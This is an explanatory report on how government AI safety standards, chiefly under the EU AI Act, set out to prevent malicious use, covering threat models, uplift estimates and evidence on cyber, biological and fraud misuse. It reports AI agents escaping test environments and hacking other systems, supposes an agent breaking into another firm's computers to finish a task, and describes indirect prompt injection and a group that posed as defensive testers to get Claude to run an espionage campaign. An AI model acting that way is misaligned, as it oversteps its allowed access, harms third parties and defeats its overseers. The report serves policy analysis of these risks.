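# Government AI safety standards and the prevention of malicious use

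## What a safety standard is and what counts as malicious exploitation

An AI safety standard is a document that sets requirements or methods for building, testing, releasing or monitoring an artificial intelligence system. Governments and the bodies they appoint write them partly to stop people from using AI for harm such as fraud, breaking into computers or getting help with a weapon. The European Union (EU) has built an elaborate link between standards and law through its AI Act of 2024, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from the EU. The United States relies more on state laws and the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards.

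Standards are voluntary in themselves, though the word tends to suggest an obligation. The European Union's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Any force a standard has usually comes from a law that refers to it or a contract that requires it.

### Five kinds of document

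People use "standard" loosely for at least five kinds of document, which differ in who wrote them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Document | Who writes it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Authorities can fine the company or restrict its product |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | No penalty, but the company must prove in some other way that it meets the law |
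| Code of practice | Usually outside experts, in a process that a public authority runs | No penalty for staying out, but the legal duty behind the code remains |
| Government guidance | A ministry, regulator or agency | Nothing directly; the company risks reading the law differently from its regulator |
| Company safety policy | The company itself | Whatever the company decides, unless a law, code or contract makes the policy binding |

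Harmonised standards for AI come from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and advise, but they do not write the text. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity".

One example of a code of practice is the European Commission's code on labelling AI-generated content, published in June 2026. The code is voluntary, as Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* explains. Companies that decline it must still meet the AI Act's labelling duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

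In practice, these documents build on one another. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to write their own safety policy, called a Safety and Security Framework. That policy must describe who in the company holds each of four responsibilities for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a checklist and advice on how to interpret this commitment. So four documents cover who answers for risk inside an AI company: a law, a code under the law, a company policy under the code, and a report on how to interpret the code. Only the law binds companies that have not signed the code.

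### Presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity is the one legal advantage that a harmonised standard has over the other voluntary documents.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as an example of high-risk AI, which includes programs that rank job applicants by their CVs. Under the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for such programs will apply from 2 December 2027. One of these rules is that the program must be able to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace what it did. The law sets this essential requirement but leaves most of the engineering open.

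The Commission therefore asks the standards bodies for a method. Their committee might write that each log entry shall carry a timestamp, the version of the program, and the actions and decisions of the recruiter using it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) suggested roughly these contents in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" only a recommendation. The JRC warns that a document made up of recommendations cannot support the presumption. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law that they serve.

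The standard does not yet give the CV company a legal advantage. The Commission first checks the text against the law and its own request, and it may refuse the standard or accept it with restrictions. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system built to the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

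A company that builds its log to the standard no longer has to defend its design line by line. An authority that thinks the log is inadequate must prove it. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which seems right, though an authority can still meet that burden. British equipment regulations have a clause headed *Presumption of conformity* that expressly makes the same kind of presumption "rebuttable".

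Following a harmonised standard protects the company less than some official descriptions suggest. The European Union's *Blue Guide* (2022), the official handbook to EU product rules, says that a harmonised standard never replaces the legal requirement and that the manufacturer remains responsible for assessing all the risks of the product. The Commission therefore overstated the protection when it wrote, in the same reply to the Ombudsman, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. Suppose that applicants learn to hide text in their CVs that tricks the program into ranking them first. If the standard has no clause on such tricks, the company is not presumed compliant on that point and still has to deal with the problem. The company also gains nothing by naming the standard in its paperwork without applying it.

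The company may also choose not to follow the standard. The European Commission says manufacturers are "free to choose another technical solution", but they must then show in their own documentation how it satisfies the law. This can be expensive for a small firm, which is one reason a voluntary standard often becomes the usual practice.

A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. It remains a standard, but companies that follow it lose some or all of the presumption that they comply with the law.

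The logging example is still hypothetical, because by late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which concerns a company's quality-management system. The lack of standards matters more for general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Article 40 covers them too, but by then the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write a standard for them. Their developers can follow the Code of Practice, but it carries no presumption of conformity. A person planning a fraud is much more likely to use a chatbot than a CV-ranking program, so the strongest legal tool in the European system is not yet available for the products where misuse is the greater worry.

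### Process, design and performance

Standards also differ in what they require. A process requirement obliges a company to have a procedure and follow it. EN 18286 consists largely of process requirements. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act. According to BSI (2026), the British standards body, the article's requirements include procedures for checking each system's design, managing data, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. An auditor can verify most of this from documents and interviews.

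A design requirement obliges the company to build in a particular feature. Bisconti and Galisai propose, for example, logs that reveal tampering and controls that let a human operator override the system. For a chatbot, the feature might be a filter that screens out requests to write fraudulent emails.

A performance requirement sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. In one of Bisconti and Galisai's examples, a standard for hospital triage tools sets a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the tool catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A chatbot standard might similarly require the system to refuse a set share of the fraudulent requests in an agreed test.

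Performance requirements look the most attractive for preventing harm, since a company can satisfy the other kinds without achieving much. It can hold every risk meeting and still release a model that complies with any request, or install a filter that users can easily bypass. But performance is also the hardest thing to write into a standard. The same AI model can give different outputs to the same input, so two laboratories running the same test may get different results. Bisconti and Galisai answer that a test counts as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, even when the outputs differ. This helps with random variation, but less with a user who rewords a request until it works, because the agreed test contains only the wordings its designers thought of.

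A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, and Bisconti and Galisai conclude that general AI standards should prescribe methods and leave thresholds to standards for particular sectors. The JRC takes a similar view on accuracy. A general standard may be unable to fix thresholds for every system, but it can require the company to show that the thresholds it chose are appropriate. Both positions are sensible, and they mean that general standards will rely heavily on process, with firm numbers set later or elsewhere.

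### Malicious exploitation

Malicious exploitation is the deliberate harmful use of AI, and it takes two forms. In misuse, a user causes harm with a working system. In an attack on an AI system, an outsider interferes with the system's data, model, inputs or secrets.

In the first case, a user asks a chatbot to write text messages that look like they come from a bank, and sends them to pensioners. Nobody has tampered with the chatbot. This is misuse, and it is still misuse if the user gets past a refusal by pretending the messages are for a novel.

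In the second case, an outsider hides instructions in a web page where human visitors won't see them. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing and sending email) reads the instructions and forwards its user's private correspondence to the outsider. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection. The user is the victim, so this is an attack on the system.

In the third, a company gives an agent a routine programming task, and the agent, without being told to, breaks into another firm's computers to finish it. This is a safety failure, possibly a grave one, but it is not malicious exploitation, because no person meant to cause the harm. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar incidents, in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the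 Commission has questioned the two companies about safety incidents.

Whether an incident counts as malicious exploitation depends on what a person intended, not on how much damage was done. Intent can be hard to determine in practice, because a firm whose computers an agent has entered may see the same traces whether a criminal gave the order, an outsider hijacked the agent, or the agent exceeded its instructions. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Limiting what an agent can access helps in all three cases. Checking customers' identities may deter the criminal, but it does not prevent an agent from exceeding an honest customer's instructions.

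Misuse here always means deliberate misuse. The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in EU product law is broader and includes carelessness. A recruiter who uses the CV-ranking program to decide whom to dismiss may be misusing it in that sense without intending any harm.

### Whom a standard can bind

Most product standards deal with accidents. Spielwarenmesse's *European Commission updates harmonised standards* reports that the EU's list of harmonised standards for general product safety, which the Commission updated in April 2026, includes gymnastic equipment and children's high chairs. Engineers can measure the force of a child leaning out of a high chair. Next year's children will lean in much the same way, and nobody is studying the chair to find out how to defeat it.

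A fraudster studies the chatbot and will not comply with any standard. Standards bind, at most, the developers who build AI systems and the deployers who use them in their own work. A standard can hinder the fraudster only through those companies, by getting them to refuse certain requests, keep useful logs, close accounts or warn the police. This makes a requirement harder to judge than one for high chairs. Besides checking that the company complies, one has to ask whether its compliance makes fraud slower, more expensive or more likely to lead to arrest, and whether the fraudster could get the same help by rewording the request or using another company's chatbot.

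Laws that target a specific misuse have the same limit. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material of people who have not consented. The ban can apply to a company that offers such a system. But the AI Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so making such material for personal use is mainly a matter for criminal law.

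## Establishing which malicious uses a standard must prevent

Every requirement in a safety standard costs companies money to meet, and many also get in the way of honest customers. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which malicious uses are serious enough to justify these burdens. Security engineers approach such decisions with a threat model, a description of who might use a system to cause harm, how they would do it and how much damage would result.

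### Building a threat model

One malicious use is sending fake bank messages written by a chatbot. A threat model for this fraud begins with the fraudster's skills and resources, since a teenager working alone needs different help from an organised gang. The standard-setter then works out what the fraudster could do without the chatbot. Scammers had templates and search engines long before they had AI, so the standard-setter counts only the help the chatbot adds to these. The number of people who might try and the damage from each success also matter.

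*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how attackers' use of AI changes the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success, first assuming that attackers hardly use AI and then assuming that they do. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage. AI mainly increased the number of attacks in some scenarios, and their success rate or the damage they caused in others.

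The estimates are rough. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the others. The human experts also disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage they would do than about their chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The exercise is still useful because it helps people who disagree about a risk find out which number they disagree about.

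### Calculating uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. The simplest way to measure it is to subtract one success rate from another:

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that amateurs attempt the bank-message scam 10,000 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time using search engines and old templates, and a chatbot raises that to 3%. Professional gangs make only ten attempts, but the chatbot raises their success rate from 50% to 80%.

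| | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 2% | 3% | 1 percentage point | 100 |
| Gangs | 10 | 50% | 80% | 30 percentage points | 3 |

The amateurs cause more of the extra damage than the gangs, unless a gang steals more than 33 times as much per success. A standard-setter who looked only at uplift would miss this and worry about the gangs.

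The chatbot may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, allow for this by comparing total harm:

extra harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

If newcomers make another 5,000 attempts and 3% succeed, the amateurs' total rises from 200 successful scams to 450. Newcomers account for 150 of the extra 250. An experiment that compares success rates will miss those 150, because the experimenters decide who takes part.

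Many serious attacks have several steps, all of which must succeed. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply together the chances of success at each step. Suppose that someone who wants to make a biological weapon has a 20% chance of writing a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 1% chance of managing the laboratory work. The chance of doing all three is 2 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of writing a workable plan to 80%, the overall chance becomes 8 in 10,000. Success is four times as likely but still very improbable, because the laboratory work is as hard as before. Whether the change matters depends on how much harm a success would do. If 100 people tried every year and each success killed 10,000, the expected toll would rise from 200 deaths a year to 800.

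The result also depends on what counts as "without AI". A company that always compares its new model with last year's could report a small uplift every year while the total grew large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) instead compares its model with public tools alone, which in that study meant internet access through an ordinary search engine. A fixed comparison like this seems safer for a standard.

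### Cyberattacks

The evidence of real misuse is strongest for hacking, partly because AI companies can watch it happen on their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described one early case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded Claude that it was helping a cybersecurity firm with defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It breached a small number of them, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

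Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much wider range of attackers, whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. A Chinese-speaking group whose members included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion collective went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

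The most informative case for a threat model may be a French-speaking activist who, acting alone, used stolen access to Claude to attack European political parties and media. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of them showing people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. If that is right, the number of people who can mount a serious attack has grown. That number is one of those on which Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most.

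Anthropic judges uplift in these cases by the speed, scale and depth of an operation rather than by a difference between success rates, and nobody knows how the activist would have fared without Claude. The company also chose the cases for being notable and novel, and states that they are not typical misuse. Microsoft provided some outside support when it described the Russian group's method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, but this does not by itself confirm how much of the work AI did.

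Anthropic analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was making offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Other companies report cases too. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation that Google made public in November 2026. The attackers' tools worked without human help but left conspicuous traces that defenders can look for. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as fully automated. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of published reports, classes 25 attacks since 2023 as run by AI on its own.

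The same database lists 80 AI-assisted attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Some of that increase probably reflects greater attention, since the database includes only attacks that someone wrote up. The quality of the evidence also varies. The compilers grade AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 attacks since 2023, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

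Tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs for the government show how quickly a threat model for hacking goes out of date. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described models that could complete some tasks requiring ten years of human experience but still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. By spring 2026 AISI had tested two models that completed one of its multi-stage attack simulations. A standard-setter relying on the December finding would have had to revise the threat model within about five months.

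### Biological weapons

Documented attempts at biological misuse are harder to find. In September 2026, WDBO reported Anthropic's statement that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. But most of what standard-setters know about uplift in biology comes from experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training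 but no instruction in the techniques. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the procedure. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, against five without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, the true effect could be anything from a large fall to more than a doubling of the success rate. AI appeared to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

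Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That confidence is limited to large effects because the trial had few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks.

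The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence about the considerably more capable models of late 2026 or users who have learned to get more out of them. For instance, participants often failed to get correct genetic sequences from the models, and a better model could remove that obstacle even if users' laboratory skills did not improve. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They did not test trained biologists, which, like the use of older models, may make AI look less dangerous than it is. However, they also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute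 and provides little evidence of how well a company's safeguards work.

Tests on paper and on computers have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

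Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased AI model helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. People with little scientific training wrote plans using either the model or ordinary internet search, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions in all four fields, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Evidently, a model can give an excellent explanation without improving the user's plan much. A standard that counted dangerous answers would therefore overstate the risk in some fields.

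The main uncertainty is how far AI's help with written work carries over to laboratory work, and the evidence conflicts. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between AI use and success in growing cells.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that several companies had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would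 meaningfully help novices.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud is far more common than attempts at biological weapons, but AI's share of it is hard to measure. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with and without AI, and the reported losses came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat that total as a lower bound because many victims never report a loss. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence against it, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

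If AI increased the losses reported to the FBI by even 1%, that would add $166 million a year. Nobody could detect that increase in the totals, which change for many other reasons. AISI has instead developed a test of how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This kind of test can show that a model is useful to a fraudster, but not how many fraudsters use it.

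Figures on sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) are even more limited. According to AAP's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that intimate images made without consent are increasingly common and disproportionately affect women and girls. It cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in simulating the undressing of women, but this figure doesn't measure how many victims there are.

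Here, though, a standard-setter doesn't need a precise uplift figure. The apps let people with no image-editing skill do in moments what once took some practice, and they are made for the harmful use. Blocking that use takes almost nothing away from honest users. This helps explain why the EU could prohibit such systems, whereas nobody proposes to prohibit chatbots that can write convincing fake messages from banks.

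### Rare catastrophes or common harm

Standard-setters disagree about whether to concentrate on rare catastrophes or everyday harm. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues summarise the laws' definition of catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law counts property damage from a single incident, so scams that took $20,000 from each of 100,000 people would cost $2 billion and still fall outside the definition if each scam were a separate incident.

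The main argument for concentrating on catastrophes is that nobody can learn from them by trial and error. If a safeguard against fraud fails, banks can refund some victims and the company can try something else, but a pandemic allows no such correction. Police, insurers and banks also deal with fraud already, while few institutions could stop someone from using a capable model to make a weapon. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse may also inconvenience honest customers less. AISI observes that misuse is easier to block where requests have few legitimate uses, and far fewer people need help with dangerous viruses than with messages to bank customers.

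People who would prioritize common harm can point out that it is certain and has identifiable victims, many with little power to protect themselves. It also produces data, so a regulator can require a safeguard, see whether losses fall, and drop the requirement if they do not. Estimates of catastrophic risk do not allow this kind of test. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too limited.

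Calculating expected harm does not settle which malicious uses a standard must prevent, because the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose AI adds a yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If that chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year. If it is one in a thousand, the expected toll is a thousand. Reasonable people can hold either view on present evidence, and their priorities will differ as a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same difficulty for policy in general. In a passage quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it warns that governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too soon, and may leave people open to serious harm if they wait for firm proof.

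It is more defensible to require different evidence for the two kinds of harm. For a possible catastrophe, a standard should require safeguards once good tests fail to rule out that a model would seriously help an attacker, and accept that some safeguards will prove unnecessary. For fraud and sexual deepfakes, it can require evidence that a safeguard reduces harm, because there is enough harm to measure. Hacking does not fit neatly into either category, since state espionage services and lone activists have used the same models in much the same way. A standard limited to billion-dollar incidents would not have covered the theft of 140,000 records from a political campaign platform.

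## Choosing who writes the standard

Once a government has decided which malicious uses to prevent, it has to choose who writes the requirements. Many of the people who best understand how criminals use chatbots work for the companies that sell them, which would have to pay to meet the standard. Officials can give a requirement legal force, but they usually know less about how the models work. A committee can include both groups, along with consumer organisations and trade unions, but its members can take years to agree.

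Governments have made different choices about who should do this work.

| Body | Who decides | Force of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (Europe) | The standards bodies of 34 European countries | Voluntary, but can carry the presumption of conformity |
| ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body | Mainly its member organisations, including companies | Voluntary, with the same possibility if the Commission requests a standard |
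| ISO/IEC SC 42 (international) | National standards bodies from around the world | Voluntary |
| NIST and CAISSI (United States) | The Commerce Department | Voluntary |
| AISI (Britain) | A government department | None; it publishes tests and research |
| TC260 (China) | A committee under government direction | Some standards are mandatory, others recommended |

### From request to citation

The quality-management standard EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to complete the European procedure. The European Commission began the process in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, by sending CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. Such a request lists the legal duties that the standards must support and sets a deadline. This one covered ten areas listed in the Commission's *General FAQ*, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

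JTC 21 could have saved work on quality management by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the organisation's own goals. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as damage to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment. A company that mainly protected its own reputation could be managing risk as ISO/IEC 42001 defines it while doing little for the people its system affects.

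JTC 21 therefore had to write a new text. Its experts join through their national standards bodies and draft in working groups. The convenor of the group responsible for EN 18286 comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. Seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every AI Act draft then in progress, and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

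The draft of EN 18286 went out for public enquiry in October 2025. In an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments from anyone, the committee revises the text, and the national bodies then vote on it. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained its legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The whole procedure took 41 months.

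### What EN 18286 requires

The enquiry draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and other applicable law. This is narrower than the definition in ISO 9001, the best-known quality standard, which also includes customers' expectations. A company that follows EN 18286 must identify all the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and write down a strategy for meeting them. The strategy has to cover the Act's seven essential requirements for high-risk systems as well as the Article 17 procedures, such as monitoring after sale.

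For each essential requirement, the company chooses and documents how it will comply. It can use a harmonised standard the Commission has cited, a specification the Commission has written itself, another standard, or its own solution. Further chapters cover staff competence, testing, suppliers, system changes and the correction of faults.

A quality system might help against people acting in bad faith, such as the applicants who hide text in their CVs to fool a ranking program. A company with a working system should notice the odd rankings through its monitoring, trace the cause, fix the program and check that the fix works. Without such a system, many companies would learn about the trick from a newspaper. But a quality system does not settle how hard the program should be to fool in the first place. A separate cybersecurity standard, which is still a draft, covers that.

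ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped to write EN 18286 and expects more from it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the benefit for consumers as stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. This seems premature because there is no cited standard yet for any of the seven essential requirements, so the strength of the safeguards will depend on the methods each company chooses.

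### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver all the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and they also missed the August deadline that the Commission set when it updated its request in June.

In their white paper on AI standards, Bisconti and Galisai give technical reasons for the difficulty. Developers update their models often, so one evaluation at launch is not enough, but repeating the full evaluation after every update could cost too much. Many companies also train on data that others collected and poorly documented. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard requiring complete control over data would block legitimate development, while one that ignored data would not make systems trustworthy. Drafters have to find a rule between these extremes and then persuade a large committee to accept it. The European Trade Union Confederation's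 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the procedure so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the wider working groups for final comments. If the result of a public enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would save any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

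Several members of the committee objected that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The fast-tracked drafts concerned the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, their datasets and bias, the subjects the committee was having the most trouble agreeing on. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

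The critics have the better argument about the treatment of comments. A security researcher might read a draft during the enquiry and find a way to pass its test with a safeguard that any fraudster could bypass. Under the normal procedure, the committee can fix the test before publishing the standard, but under the shortened one it can publish the standard with the loophole and then start work on a correction. If the Commission misses the problem in its own review, companies get the presumption of conformity for a safeguard that fails. But without a standard, companies choose their own tests, which may be worse. The shortcut would be easier to defend if corrections took only months.

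It has not produced the standards on time. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed 35 JTC 21 documents as still under development in July 2026, including the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. The risk-management draft, on which much of the rest depends, went out to the national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. The public in Germany could comment on it until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page about the draft from the German standards body DIN.

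The delay has already changed the law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as CV-ranking programs, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. It cites the late standards as one of the reasons.

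Companies that would rather not have these duties have gained more than a year without them because a committee on which some of them sit ran late. There is no evidence that anyone delayed the work on purpose. But the arrangement rewards delay, and a safer law would state in advance what applies if the standards are not ready.

The AI Act contains such a fallback. If the standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power at that stage and might issue guidance instead. In October it proposed to change the general rules. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common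 specifications, and cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four.

### No request for general-purpose models

All ten areas in the Commission's standards request concern high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models, which are the subject of most of the evidence on misuse. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission refers developers to the Code of Practice instead.

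If the Commission requested a standard in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in May 2030. In Britain, AISI's findings on what models could do in a cyberattack went out of date in about five months. A standard that named particular tests or scores in 2026 would therefore be of little use against hackers in 2030.

The Commission may be right to prefer a code for now, since outside experts can revise one faster than JTC 21 can revise a standard. But developers have less reason to follow a code, because it carries no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard could still cover things that change slowly, such as how companies report incidents, how long they keep logs and who may stop a release.

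### Industry influence and secrecy

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards, and that the public could not find out who took part. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public.

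The group's legal argument rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing their text. The group reasoned that if the finished text is law, the drafting should meet the same openness requirements as lawmaking.

The Commission disagreed in its reply of February 2026. It argued that the court's reasoning does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The group also wanted to borrow the conflict-of-interest rules from the Commission's own expert groups, but the Commission said these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and so deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

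The Commission addressed the issue of industry dominance by citing a March 2025 survey of JTC 21, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a questionnaire, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The category of "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose those clients. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a company that can pay three engineers to attend every meeting will probably shape the text more than a charity that sends one person when it can. The EU tries to reduce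 this imbalance by giving the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions a total of about €4.2 million a year for standardisation work of every kind.

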